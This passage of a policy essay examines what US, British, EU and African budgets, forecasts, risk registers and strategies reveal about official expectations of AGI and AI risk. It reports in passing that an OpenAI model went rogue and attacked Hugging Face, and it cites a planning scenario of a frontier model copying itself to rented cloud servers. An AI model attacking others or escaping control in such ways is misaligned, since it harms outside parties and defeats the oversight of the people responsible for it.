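According to a summary by Federal Budget IQ, Congress told NIST to spend "no less than" $55 million on AI research and measurement, including "up to" $10 million through CAISI, the office that tests frontier models. The difference in wording is only slight evidence that legislators thought CAISI mattered less, because they often write "up to" in spending instructions.

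For 2027 the administration asked to raise CAISI's budget from a base of $11 million to $27 million and add 34 posts (NIST, *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*). *NIST Budget Update*, a presentation by two NIST officials (Gates and Szakal, 2026), gives the new total as $28 million, apparently because it counts an inflation adjustment of about $1 million for all of NIST's AI work as part of CAISI's increase.

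The same request would cut NIST's budget by 54%, from $1.847 billion to $853.9 million. Two-thirds of the reduction comes from removing one-off local projects that members of Congress had added for 2026. Without those projects, the cut is 28%. CAISI would get the only programme increase in NIST's request, while quantum research would lose 32% and biotechnology 35%. Officials chose to more than double CAISI's small budget while cutting almost everything else at NIST, which is better evidence of their priorities than the same increase would be in a growing budget.

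NIST's $16 million increase is poor evidence that officials expected AGI, because officials worried only about misuse and competition with China would have written much the same budget justification. NIST allotted $11 million to rapid testing for capabilities, vulnerabilities and national security threats, and $5 million to research, publishing evaluations, and promoting AI that "protects free speech and American values". The justification mentions cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats and Chinese models, but not AGI or loss of human control.

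NIST promised that with the extra money it would publish eight reports on frontier models in 2027 instead of four. In June 2026, about two months after the request went to Congress, the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The Office of Senator Budd (2026) released a letter asking two White House officials about reports of the ban. CAISI kept testing models, but published reports were the only output the administration had asked Congress to use to measure the new spending, and it had now banned them.

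### How old a budget's beliefs are

Officials start work on a federal budget long before anyone spends it. Gates and Szakal's calendar shows NIST preparing its 2028 request during fiscal 2026. NIST sends its request to the Commerce Department, which sends its own version to the White House budget office. The president later sends the result to Congress. If NIST kept to the same schedule a year earlier, it prepared its 2027 request by September 2025.

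| Step in the 2027 budget | Date |
|---|---|
| NIST prepares its request | By about September 2025 |
| White House review | Still under way on March 27, 2026 |
| President's request reaches Congress | April 2026 |
| House committee approves its bill | May 13, 2026 |
| Fiscal year begins, under a stopgap law | October 1, 2026 |
| Senate committee releases its bill | Mid-November 2026 |
| Stopgap law expires | December 11, 2026 |
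| Fiscal year ends | September 30, 2027 |

The March date comes from an earlier version of Gates and Szakal's presentation. Officials could revise the request until then, and it refers to the AI Action Plan that the White House published in July 2025, so they must have written some of it after that. Even so, money that CAISI spends in September 2027 could reflect what somebody at NIST believed two years earlier.

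This delay matters because of events in the spring of 2026. Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were much better than earlier models at carrying out large cyberattacks on their own. According to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that wants more money for CAISI, the White House hastily formed a task force, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called in the heads of banks. IFP points out that officials had prepared the $27 million request before either model was released. The request is therefore evidence of what they expected before the scare. The 2028 request, which the president should send to Congress in 2027, will be the first that officials drafted after it.

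The administration's 2027 request proposed cutting $707 million from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend power grids, banks and other essential services. Two months later, an executive order gave the agency new AI duties. Timing also helps explain this apparent contradiction. Officials proposed the cut before they could react to Mythos, and Republicans had long complained about CISA's past work on election misinformation. The cut is therefore weak evidence of how dangerous anyone thought AI was, or that the order was merely symbolic.

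IFP also reports that CISA still had no access to Mythos weeks after its release. This suggests poor coordination or a lack of urgency at a time when other officials were alarmed. The budget calendar can't explain the delay, because an agency can arrange access to a model without waiting for an appropriation.

### What Congress did with the request

Congress often ignores presidents' budget requests. For 2026 the administration requested $832 million for NIST, and Congress provided $1.847 billion, or $1.184 billion excluding local projects. The Senate Appropriations Committee described this as rejecting a plan to "slash" NIST's research. The request alone was therefore a poor guide to what the United States government as a whole believed.

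The House Appropriations Committee voted 32 to 28 for a 2027 spending bill that would give NIST about $1.3 billion, according to its *Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act* (2026). The bill includes $725 million for NIST's laboratories, slightly less than the president requested, and $275 million for local projects, about ten times the president's request for CAISI. Local projects are more visible to voters than model evaluations are. The Senate Appropriations Committee's summary of the Senate bill, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, lists $1.1 billion for NIST and no separate figure for CAISI.

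The two chambers had still not agreed on final sums in late November, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*. A stopgap law was keeping agencies open until December 11. It also extended the technology fund that had lent CAISI money (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*). Stopgaps usually hold spending near the previous year's rate, but CAISI's loan covered only fiscal 2025 and 2026. Unless some of the loan was left over, CAISI began fiscal 2027 with about a third less money, at an annual rate, than the year before. That drop would only be the result of an expired loan and a late budget, but an outsider might read it as a loss of interest in AI risk just after the Mythos scare.

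A second bill would write CAISI into law and authorize $20 million a year for it from 2027 to 2032. An authorization permits spending up to a limit but doesn't provide money. The House science committee approved the bill unanimously in June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Its sponsor, the California Republican Jay Obernolte, called $20 million "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but withdrew the amendment, saying nobody could yet know how much CAISI needed.

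Transformer gives a different reason for the low figure. Its sources said a House rule stops such bills from exceeding a ceiling set by the appropriations committee, currently $20 million, and that this blocked attempts to go higher. Both accounts could be true. But if the rule fixed the number, it would have been the same even if every member of the science committee had been very worried about AI, so it is not evidence of the committee's views.

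### What the office would need

IFP estimated the cost of CAISI's work by listing the tasks that the AI Action Plan and the commerce secretary had given it, then pricing the staff, computing and contracts for each. Its estimate was $26 million a year for a minimal office and $84 million for one that could do all the tasks. In *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, the Federation of American Scientists proposed a larger office that would also have its own high-security computing centre. It estimated that this office would cost $155 million to $275 million to set up, then $67 million to $155 million a year to run.

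| Annual sum for CAISI | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| $10 million | Appropriation for 2024, 2025 and 2026 |
| About $15 million | Available in 2026, with the loan |
| $20 million | House bill's authorization |
| $27–28 million | Administration's request for 2027 |
| $26 million | Minimal office, by IFP's estimate |
| $84 million | Fully equipped office, by IFP's estimate |
| $67–155 million | Enlarged office, by FAS's estimate |
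| Close to $100 million | Obernolte's estimate |

The administration's request would pay for IFP's minimal office and about a third of the full one. These estimates come from people who want a bigger CAISI, and they aren't independent of one another or of practice abroad. IFP checked its staffing figures against other organizations, including the British government's AI Security Institute, so its full version was likely to end up near the British budget, as it did.

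### Britain and the European Union

Britain's AI Security Institute tests frontier models and studies how to make them safe. Its budget is £66 million (about $88 million at $1.33 to the pound) in 2025/26 and £60 million a year after that until 2029/30. According to Transformer, the institute has almost six times CAISI's funding. It also has more than three times the staff. Transformer notes that the safety documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with recent models list several weaknesses found by the British institute but none found by CAISI.

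IFP calculates that the United States would spend $850 million a year on this work if it devoted the same share of its government budget to it as Britain does. The figure depends heavily on what counts as the budget. Britain's £66 million is about 0.005% of its total public spending, which is roughly £1.35 trillion. The same share of US federal spending, roughly $7 trillion, would be about $340 million. That is still more than 20 times what CAISI had in 2026.

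The British plan is nevertheless a cut, from £66 million to £60 million, or 9% before inflation. If prices rise by 2% a year, the institute will have 16% less in real terms in 2029/30 than in 2025/26, and at 3% inflation it will have 19% less. If ministers expected AI to become far more powerful by 2030, they might have planned for a larger testing institute. But governments often plan flat sums for later years and add to them when the time comes, and the £66 million may have included purchases that don't recur. A decision to add money would be better evidence of current beliefs than the flat funding plan is.

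The institute's plan totals £240 million over the four years from 2026/27. That is 12% of the £2 billion the government has committed to its AI Opportunities Action Plan, which is meant to expand computing capacity and spread the use of AI. The comparable American share is much lower. The $27 million requested for CAISI is about half of one percent of the $5 billion the United States has pledged to boost AI in government-backed scientific research (Kovac, 2026). The comparison is rough because the British and American programmes have different purposes and may cover different periods, but these differences are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

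The contrast looks more extreme in the European Union. Von der Leyen said in November 2026 that Europe planned seven "gigafactories", large computing centres for AI, for about €30 billion, according to Xinhua's *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness* (2026). The AI Office, which supervises the makers of general-purpose models, is part of a Commission department, so its full cost is harder to isolate than the British institute's. To match the British ratio of 12%, the office would need €3.6 billion, which is more than any office that reads safety reports and tests models could sensibly spend.

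Computing centres cost much more than evaluations whatever a government believes about catastrophe, so comparing spending on the two is a poor guide to its beliefs. The gigafactories are also partnerships with companies, so the €30 billion isn't all public money. A better comparison is between a testing office's budget and the amount the office could use. By that standard, Britain pays for about all of IFP's full list of tasks, while the United States paid for less than a fifth of it in 2026.

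### Three explanations for the small American sums

The simplest explanation is that officials doubt the danger. The spending rule for preventing a catastrophe gives a rough estimate of how much they would have to doubt it. Raising funding from the requested $27 million to IFP's $84 million would cost $57 million a year. If a year of the extra work removed one-thousandth of the risk of a $10 trillion catastrophe, the money would be well spent as long as the probability of the catastrophe was above 0.57%. A government that made this calculation and refused must have thought the probability was lower than that, or that the work would remove less than a thousandth of the risk.

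There is little sign that CAISI's small budget reflects a considered judgment that more testing would be useless. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House committee that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources". FedScoop reports that Obernolte used the same hearing to cite OpenAI's disclosure, a day earlier, that one of its models had gone rogue and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Kratsios was agreeing with a friendly questioner and did not have to find the money, so his remark is only weak evidence against such a judgment.

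A government might also spend little because it expects companies to pay. This explanation fits Europe well, where the law requires the makers of the most capable models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks at their own expense. The regulator needs only enough staff to check the results, so a small public budget is compatible with serious concern. In the United States the companies' commitments are voluntary. IFP assigns few government staff to measuring general capabilities in its estimates because industry already does this well, but it also notes that competition leads companies to keep much of what they know about their models secret. Officials who feared AI and relied on companies to deal with it would therefore want someone in government who could tell whether the companies were right.

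The third possibility is that CAISI couldn't use much more money. Kratsios told the committee that people who can test frontier models could easily earn more in the private sector. In its request, NIST offered its most senior new AI scientists about $169,000 a year and assumed that hiring delays would leave it with only 25 full-time workers from the 34 new posts. CAISI has also had trouble keeping a director. The White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started in April 2026. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months (Bennet 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*).

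In 2025 Congress appropriated $51.0 million for all of NIST's AI work, and NIST's accounts show that it committed only $38.2 million, or 75%. Its quantum and biotechnology programmes each committed at least 97% of their appropriations. All three programmes had about 83 full-time workers for every 100 posts, so unfilled jobs don't explain the difference. The AI programme must have been slower to commit money for other things, such as contracts, equipment or grants, as one would expect of a newer programme. NIST planned to catch up in 2026 by committing $70.0 million against an appropriation of $56.0 million. CAISI was only about a fifth of the AI work these figures cover.

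So there was probably a limit to how fast CAISI could grow, and it would have struggled to spend $100 million in the first year it had that budget. But that doesn't explain why it didn't grow at all for three years. The British institute started at about the same time, had to recruit from the same companies, and now spends almost six times as much. A limit on growth also doesn't explain the planned British cut, since the British institute has already spent £66 million in a year and could do so again.

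The flat $10 million is better explained by a lack of urgency than by disbelief. Two administrations and two Congresses kept the office open but saw no need to expand frontier testing quickly. That is moderate evidence that few people with power over the budget expected a catastrophe within the next couple of years, and much weaker evidence of what they expected by 2035.

How a government's budget responds to news is a better test of its beliefs than the budget's size. On November 12, 2026, the White House asked Congress for $30.1 billion to modernize air traffic control. The Federal Aviation Administration grounded flights across the country the next day, and by November 17 the White House had raised its request to $50.1 billion, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation. After Mythos, by contrast, NIST officials were still presenting the old $28 million figure in mid-June. Grounded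 planes are a problem everyone can see, including members of Congress, who fly often. Even so, the episode shows that the budget calendar doesn't have to delay a government's response.

### Money for building AI

Governments may be spending heavily on AI infrastructure because they expect AGI, but a government that only wanted jobs and less dependence on foreign suppliers might buy the same chips and data centres. Chips become outdated within several years, so a government that buys them in bulk presumably expects to use them heavily soon, but heavy use of existing models would justify the purchase.

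Suppose an observer thinks there is a 70% chance that the EU would plan its gigafactories if its leaders expected AGI within five years, and a 50% chance if they did not (both numbers are invented). The likelihood ratio is 1.4, so the plan would raise a 20% estimate that the leaders expect AGI within five years to 26%. On these numbers, even a €30 billion plan is weak evidence of what they expect.

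The details of a programme can reveal more than its size. A government racing to build AGI would probably concentrate its chips in one or two enormous sites, guard them against theft and accept high costs to finish early. The EU plans seven sites at an average of about €4.3 billion each, which suits a union whose members all want a share. The US House science committee voted 29 to 0 to make permanent a national programme that gives researchers and students access to computing power and data. Obernolte argued for it by saying that universities shouldn't be shut out of advanced research. Both programmes look more like industrial and science policy than a race, although officials who expected AGI could support them too.

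Spending cuts can also be evidence of what a government believes. Kratsios told lawmakers in July that overall federal research funding would fall in 2027, while the government pledged $5 billion for AI in science. The president asked Congress to cut the National Science Foundation from $8.75 billion to $3.96 billion and concentrate what remained on AI, quantum research and the Genesis Mission, a federal effort to speed up science with AI. The request would also have closed the foundation's directorate for social, behavioural and economic sciences. Officials might fund computers over researchers because they think AI will soon do most research. They might also do so because they like AI and want a smaller civilian government, and the administration sought deep cuts in nearly every civilian research agency. Neither bill in Congress would cut the foundation as deeply as the president asked,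 with the House bill providing $7 billion and the Senate bill $8.83 billion.

Defence spending is even harder to interpret. The administration requested $1.5 trillion for 2027, which Congress had not enacted by mid-August (Daniels, 2026, *Tracking FY 2027 Defense Appropriations, Reconciliation, and the Supplemental Request*). AI spending is spread across programmes for drones, logistics, intelligence and cyber operations, so any total depends on choices such as how much of a drone's cost to count as AI. If 1% of the request went on AI, that would be $15 billion, more than 500 times the request for CAISI. Most of that $15 billion could go to systems that recognize vehicles or predict when engines will fail, which a military would want even if AGI were impossible.

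### Spending that governments keep secret

The United States publishes the total budget of its intelligence agencies, more than $100 billion a year, but not how they spend it. A programme that received one-thousandth of that total would have ten times CAISI's appropriation, and the public couldn't see it. Published budgets therefore can't rule out a secret testing programme much larger than the public one.

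Secrecy probably hides some kinds of AI work more than others. Intelligence agencies have obvious reasons to study Chinese models and how AI could help attackers break into computer networks. They have less reason to lead the study of whether an American company could lose control of its own model, and the people who know most about that risk are employed by the companies. Secret spending would therefore be more likely to reflect fear of China or of cyberattacks than fear of AGI itself.

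The executive order of June 2026 gave the director of the National Security Agency, whose budget is secret, a role in AI security. If the agency has since taken on much of the testing of frontier models, federal spending on AI risk could have risen several times over while CAISI's appropriation stayed at $10 million.

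## Official forecasts, risk registers and national strategies

Budgets depend on economic forecasts, which are the closest most governments come to publishing a numerical expectation about AI. In the United States, the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), a nonpartisan agency that works for Congress, issues a yearly baseline forecast of the economy and the budget that assumes current law stays in place. In February 2026, CBO (2026) projected that federal debt would rise from 101% of gross domestic product (GDP) to 120% in 2036, passing the 1946 record of 106%. It expected AI to speed up productivity growth in later years, but listed this among several influences, including an ageing population, that would partly offset one another.

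CBO expects AI to have a small effect on the economy. Its forecasters added 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth, according to AEI's *The Congressional Budget Office's Updated Projections* (2026). Bove (2026) reports in *Trump's immigration curbs will help take 2.4 million people out of the workforce* that this would leave output 1% higher by 2036 than it would have been without AI. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) explain in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* that the 0.1 points apply to total factor productivity, which is how much businesses produce from a given amount of labour and capital. They estimate that an extra 0.5 points a year would raise GDP by about 5% after a decade, so 0.1 points should raise it by about 1%, which matches the figure Bove reports.

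CBO comes closer than almost any other institution to holding a belief about what AI will do to the economy. Congress created it to make forecasts and relies on them when estimating what bills will cost. In its January update, CBO (2026) named the 11 people who prepared the economic forecast. By Doerfler's test, a group can think something if it has assigned the thinking to somebody, so the forecast belongs to the institution. Individual members of Congress may still expect something quite different.

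### What a tenth of a point implies

It is tempting to conclude from such a small number that CBO's economists think transformative AI is very unlikely. Whether this follows depends on what kind of number it is. Suppose first that it is an average over everything that might happen. Let *p* be the probability of transformative AI, *g* the number of points it would add to annual growth, and *s* the number that ordinary AI would add:

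average boost = *p* × *g* + (1 − *p*) × *s*

If transformative AI would add 5 points a year, an average of 0.1 points means *p* is at most 0.1/5, or 2%. It reaches 2% only if ordinary AI adds nothing, and falls to about 1% if ordinary AI adds 0.05 points.

The limit also depends on when the boom starts. If growth is 5 points higher in only the last two years of a decade, it averages one point a year higher over the decade, which raises the limit from 2% to 10%. Someone who expected AGI in 2034 could therefore accept the same 0.1-point figure while being five times as confident in AGI as someone who expected it immediately.

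However, the number is probably a median rather than an average, since CBO writes that it develops its projections so that they "fall in the middle of the range of likely outcomes". A median can stay the same however extreme the outcomes on either side are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forecaster sees a 30% chance that AI adds nothing, a 30% chance that it adds 0.1 points and a 40% chance that it adds 5 points. The median is 0.1, because lower and higher outcomes each have less than a 50% chance. The average is just over 2 points, about 20 times as large. A central estimate of 0.1 is therefore compatible with any probability of a boom below 50%.

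But a forecaster near that limit would need to hold an odd combination of views. The one in the example thinks AI is quite likely to transform the economy and that, if it doesn't, there is an even chance it will do nothing. Most people who give transformative AI a 40% chance also expect ordinary AI to be rather useful, so their central estimate would be higher than 0.1. The word "likely" adds another difficulty, because the economists may have set aside outcomes they considered unlikely and then taken the middle of the rest. In that case, a 10% chance of a boom might not have affected the number.

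CBO's *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (2026) gives a two-thirds chance that growth, before adjusting for inflation, will average between 2.7% and 5.1% a year from the end of 2024 to the end of 2036. If the remaining third divides evenly between the two sides, there is about a one-in-six chance of faster growth. AI that added 5 points every year from 2027 would raise the 12-year average by about 4 points, putting it well above the range unless inflation collapsed. Taken literally, then, the range leaves at most a one-in-six chance of such a boom. If AI added the 5 points only in 2035 and 2036, the average would rise by just 0.8 points, from 3.9% in the middle of the range to 4.7%, which is still within it. The range is therefore some evidence that CBO thinks a long boom starting soon is unlikely, but hardly any evidence that it thinks AGI in 2035 is unlikely. Forecasters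 also tend to base such ranges on past forecast errors, all of which come from a period without AGI.

CBO also finished the forecast on December 3, 2025, months before Claude Mythos alarmed the White House. It still projected average growth of 1.8% a year when it analysed the budget that the president sent to Congress in April 2026, according to American Action Forum's *CBO's Estimate of the President's FY 2027 Budget*. Using the same economic forecast makes it easier to see what the president's policies would change, so the unchanged projection doesn't show that the economists were unimpressed by the new models.

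CBO's *How Changes in Economic Conditions Might Affect the Federal Budget* also presents four scenarios, each of which would increase deficits by between $166 billion and $379 billion over ten years. A surge in productivity would normally reduce deficits, so the four presumably did not include an AI boom. That may not reflect CBO's view of AI, since an agency that warns legislators about debt has good reason to focus on bad news.

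Douglas Elmendorf, who co-wrote the fiscal policy paper and directed CBO from 2009 to 2015, told The Center Square that he would "put in a bigger boost" for AI if he were writing the forecast, but that he didn't think anybody could know the right figure. He also said he had seen no sign that Congress was grappling with what AI would do to taxes and spending. His comment about Congress is more useful for judging official expectations, because a legislature that expected AI to displace millions of workers would have an obvious interest in how that would affect its revenue.

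Dynan and colleagues examine four scenarios. In the most extreme, productivity grows one percentage point a year faster than CBO projects, 6% of workers lose their place in the economy, and all the extra income goes to owners of capital in the richest fifth of the population. That boost is ten times CBO's but only a fifth of the 5 points in the calculation above. The economists present the scenarios as illustrations and decline to give them probabilities.

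Dynan and colleagues' work also shows why the debt projection is a worse guide to belief than the growth forecast. In their mildest scenario, an extra half a percentage point of growth a year lowers debt after three decades by 39% of GDP. About 30 points of that come from government spending growing more slowly than the rest of the economy, partly because the pensions of people who have already retired rise with prices rather than wages. They doubt that politicians would let this happen. CBO has to project current law even when nobody expects it to survive, so its debt figure of 120% partly reflects that requirement.

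### The White House forecast

The White House publishes its own, much more optimistic economic forecast with the president's budget. The 2026 figures come from CBO's January update and Axios' *Trump's all guns, no butter budget proposal* (2026). The White House debt figure comes from *An Overview of the President's FY 2027 Budget* by the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget, which campaigns for lower deficits.

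| | CBO | White House |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in 2026, after inflation | 2.2% | 3.5% |
| Average growth to 2036, after inflation | 1.8% | 3.0% |
| Debt in 2036, before any new policies | 120% of GDP | 95% of GDP |

Over ten years, the difference in average growth would make the economy about 12% larger. The White House's *Analytical Perspectives* (2026) projects that GDP before adjusting for inflation will rise from $29.3 trillion in 2024 to $53.2 trillion in 2036, or 5.1% a year. That rate is at the top of CBO's two-thirds range, so CBO sees about a one-in-six chance that growth will be at least as high as the White House's central forecast.

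Much of the optimism is about productivity. The administration projects that output per hour will grow by 2.9% a year, compared with 2.1% between 1953 and 2019, according to Econbrowser's *What Drives the Administration's Trend GDP Forecast?* (2026). The White House's *The Year in Review and the Years Ahead* (2026) reports that growth since late 2019 has also been 2.1% a year. Axios suggested that AI advances might explain the expected acceleration.

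The White House may have other reasons to forecast fast growth, which makes the president's tax and spending plans look affordable. Under CBO's slower growth forecast, the budget would raise $7.8 trillion less than the White House expects, according to American Action Forum. The administration has also argued that productivity gains from AI justify lower interest rates, a case that CBO's tiny estimate of those gains weakens, as Lawder and Cowan reported for Reuters. Econbrowser found that the White House's growth path was higher than that of the most optimistic economist in a Wall Street Journal survey. In 2017, more than five years before ChatGPT, Trump's first budget also assumed that growth would reach 3%. The current 3% forecast is therefore very weak evidence of what the administration believes about AI.

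Even if AI explained the whole gap, the White House would be predicting a 12% gain, which would make AI about as important as computers and the internet. The White House's *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a chapter in the president's annual economic report, cites an estimate that information technology raised American GDP by about 14%. A gain of that size would be large, but people usually expect more than that from AGI.

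The White House's economists considered AGI in the chapter, defining it as a hypothetical AI that could perform all the intellectual tasks humans can. They point out that such a system would be superintelligent if it worked at computer speed. They also cite a calculation by the economist Robin Hanson that growth would reach 45% a year if AI could do every human task. At that rate, an economy would be about 41 times as large after ten years.

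After reporting this, they place the implications of AGI "generally outside the scope" of the chapter and analyse specialized AI instead. Averaging in even a 5% chance of Hanson's growth rate for the whole decade would have added about 2 percentage points a year to their forecast. The official 3% therefore describes a future without AGI and doesn't show how likely they think that future is. Someone who looked for AGI only in the budget tables would have found no sign of it and might have concluded that the question had never come up.

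The White House's collection of studies on AI's economic effects contains a wide range of estimates. Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add 0.9% to 1.6% to American GDP over ten years, Goldman Sachs expects it to add 7% to world GDP, and Iñaki Aldasoro and colleagues estimate 20% to 45% for the United States. CBO's 1% is near the bottom. The White House argues that recent investment seems to rule out the lowest estimates, because spending on AI raised GDP at an annual rate of 1.3% in the first half of 2025. But Acemoglu was estimating the effect of businesses using AI, whereas building a data centre adds to GDP during construction even if nobody ever finds a profitable use for its chips.

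The Office for Budget Responsibility, which produces the forecasts behind the UK budget, has been more pessimistic. In November 2025 it cut its estimate of medium-term productivity growth from 1.3% to 1.0% a year, after many years of disappointing figures. Any gain it expected from AI was too small to offset the effect of those figures. This is moderate evidence that its central expectation did not include AGI by 2030. As with CBO, the forecast is much weaker evidence of what probability its economists would have given to AGI if asked.

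### AI in the British risk register

Officials who compile a risk register are supposed to consider outcomes other than the central one that economic forecasters describe. The register ranks possible emergencies by how likely they are and how much harm they would do. Britain's public register is based on the confidential National Security Risk Assessment.

In the 2025 register, officials treat AI as a chronic risk, a continuing pressure that makes other problems worse, rather than an acute risk that could become an emergency on a particular day. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) reports that the assessment behind the register excludes emerging risks that are more than two years away or that officials expect to occur less than once in 100,000 years.

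The two-year limit alone could keep AGI out. An official who thought in January 2025 that there was a 30% chance of losing control of an AI system in 2030 could not have recorded it as an emergency. The likelihood threshold is about one in 50,000 over two years, and almost anyone who takes loss of control seriously would put the chance higher than that. If officials had estimated the probability and left the danger out because it was too low, that would have been strong evidence that they did not take it seriously. But they had already classed AI as a chronic risk, so they may never have needed to estimate the probability of a particular AI emergency.

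Mengesha and colleagues argue that these rules exclude, by definition, the kind of surprise that AI is likely to produce. People were criticizing the register for its gaps before the current wave of AI. In January 2021 the Royal United Services Institute, a defence think tank, published John Raine's article "Half of the National Risk Register Is Missing". The Royal Academy of Engineering later reviewed the government's method and recommended preparing for a wider range of scenarios and paying more attention to how risks affect one another.

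Britain also checks whether it could respond to emergencies in general. In 2026 the Cabinet Office, which coordinates government departments, led a National Capabilities Assessment that covered 23 kinds of response across government. Mengesha and colleagues consider this the only way Britain currently prepares for a sudden AI crisis. They found no body responsible for working out what departments would need to be able to do in one. Without such a body, these preparations are also likely to go unfunded, since somebody has to ask for the money.

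They propose that officials start with a varied set of imagined crises, such as a frontier model copying itself to rented cloud computers, instead of asking how likely each crisis is. Officials would ask who would notice, which agency would take charge and what legal powers it would have to shut the model down. They would then look for abilities that are useful in many of the crises, or that nothing else could replace in the worst ones.

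The researchers tried this on 28 scenarios involving loss of control, seizures of power, biological weapons and cyberattacks. They listed 65 abilities that a government might need but had time to rate only 13, each at most twice. Some loss-of-control scenarios required up to 12 of those 13. The researchers made the ratings themselves and describe the results as preliminary. They did the work in an Arcadia Impact programme for people studying how to govern AI, so they were unlikely to conclude that governments had prepared enough. Still, even a small group can see that no agency has the job.

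If governments adopted this approach, their preparations would reveal less about what they expect, because a ministry could rehearse shutting down a runaway model without estimating how likely one was. The same applies to the steps that Toner recommended to the Senate.

### Scenarios for 2030

In June 2026 Britain's Government Office for Science, which advises ministers on scientific questions, published *AI Scenarios 2030* to help officials plan. It describes five possible worlds, including "Take-off" and "Slow Burn". Mengesha and colleagues compared their own crises with these worlds and found that each crisis could occur in at least two of the five, though most fitted Take-off better than Slow Burn. They complain that the office explores what the world might look like but not what departments should be able to do about it.

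People who write scenarios choose them to differ from one another, rather than to forecast what will happen, so that a plan that works in all of them has a good chance of working in whatever happens. Five scenarios do not each have a 20% probability, and their probabilities needn't add up to 100%, because the future can easily match none of them. The same office published an earlier set of five scenarios for 2030 in October 2023. The office's staff could not have expected both the scenario that featured highly capable AI that was hard to predict and the one titled "AI Disappoints".

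Adding detail also makes a scenario more vivid and less probable. "AI causes a crisis by 2030" is more likely than "AI causes a crisis by 2030 that begins with a cyberattack on a port", because every instance of the second is also an instance of the first. Readers tend to feel that the second is more likely because the port is easier to picture. Officials who want a lively discussion have a reason to include the port, just as the designers of pandemic exercises had a reason to specify how many people fell ill.

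The choice of scenarios is still some evidence of what the office believes. An office that considered rapid progress absurd would probably not have risked looking foolish to ministers by making it one of five scenarios. Take-off's inclusion suggests that the office thought it possible enough to plan for, which could mean a probability of 2% or 40%. A department's response would narrow that range. For example, the Treasury might test its tax revenue against Take-off and change a plan as a result, which would mean giving something up to prepare for the scenario.

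### American, British and European strategies

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 contains more than 90 recommended actions to speed up innovation, build infrastructure and promote American technology abroad. It describes AI as bringing an industrial revolution, an information revolution and a renaissance all at once. It sets no target date for AGI and doesn't estimate when AGI might arrive. Its nearest reference to loss of control is a proposed research programme, led by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, on understanding how AI systems work, keeping them under control and making them robust. It also recommends that officials test frontier models for national security risks and add AI to their incident response plans.

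The plan assigns most of its actions to particular agencies. Few of the actions have a deadline, whereas the Super Intelligence Force had 120 days to produce its report. None has its own funding, and the budget request that followed would have paid for only part of the work that the plan gave to CAISI. A White House that already controls the agencies can easily assign them tasks, so the assignments are weaker evidence of urgency than deadlines or funding would have been.

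National security strategies cover so much that AI gets little space. The American strategy of late 2025 says that American technology and standards should lead the world in AI, biotechnology and quantum computing. This is a goal about competition, and a government could hold it even if it expected AI to improve little after 2025. Britain's strategy of June 2025 promises to spend 5% of GDP on national security by 2035. But NATO members agreed on the same target that week, with Russia as their main concern, so a reader can't infer what the British government believes about AI from the size of the pledge or its deadline.

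The European Commission was more willing to mention AGI. Its AI Continent Action Plan of April 2025 presented the next generation of frontier models as a step towards AGI and used this to argue for building gigafactories. At the time, the Commission proposed a €20 billion fund for up to five of them, so here AGI is linked to both money and a responsible institution. But the Commission was asking governments and companies to help pay for the gigafactories, and mentioning AGI made them sound more necessary. This makes the reference less reliable as evidence of what the Commission believed, as with the prediction in von der Leyen's budget speech.

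### What silence in a strategy can show

Officials can leave AGI out of a strategy for reasons that have little to do with whether they expect it. A growth strategy is partly meant to attract investors, so a paragraph on losing control of AI would be out of place. One sceptical department may have removed a sentence that all the others believed. Intelligence assessments of AGI may be secret. Authors may also decide, as the White House's economists did, that they can't say anything useful about AGI with the data they have.

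An omission is stronger evidence of what a government believes when the document's purpose called for the subject. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 95% of governments that don't expect AGI soon would leave it out of a growth strategy, as would 85% of those that do. The omission then lowers the estimated chance that a government expects AGI soon from 20% to about 18%. If 60% of governments that don't expect AGI soon would omit it from a detailed plan for AI emergencies, but only 10% of those that do, that omission lowers the estimate from 20% to 4%. The weak treatment of AI emergencies in Britain's risk planning would therefore be stronger evidence than anything missing from its growth plans, if the two-year horizon and the chronic classification didn't offer another explanation.

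Counting how often a document mentions AGI can also understate AGI's importance in it. The commission that called for an AGI "Manhattan Project" hardly mentioned AGI in its report but made it the subject of its first recommendation.

### African strategies

Most governments will use frontier AI without building it, and their strategies show what officials emphasize when they have little influence over the companies that build it. For *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (2026), Iluobe and Selvan read AI strategies and policy frameworks from 13 African countries and the African Union, along with 35 speeches, press releases and statements from 2023 to 2026. They rated each strategy by hand for its emphasis on development and on safety.

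All 14 strategies got the top rating for development. Nigeria wants AI to help it become a trillion-dollar economy, and Rwanda wants to be a hub for the continent. Safety ratings varied. Nigeria's and Morocco's strategies scored high, five scored medium to high, South Africa's scored medium, and six scored low.

A high score for safety did not mean that a government was worried about AGI. Iluobe and Selvan distinguish near-term harms, such as disinformation, biased algorithms and job losses, from longer-term ones, such as the concentration of power in a few companies or states and advanced systems pursuing goals that conflict with human welfare. Governments concentrated overwhelmingly on the near-term harms. Kenya discussed the power of technology platforms and Nigeria included a formal framework for assessing risk, but there was little sustained discussion anywhere of increasingly capable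 frontier systems. Nearly all the strategies were fairly specific about institutions and implementation, but the researchers found that institutions, monitoring and international commitments for the longer-term risks were largely missing.

Ten of these governments, counting the African Union as one, appear in both the strategies and the speeches. Five of the ten got the same safety rating for both.

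| | Safety in the strategy | Safety in speeches and statements |
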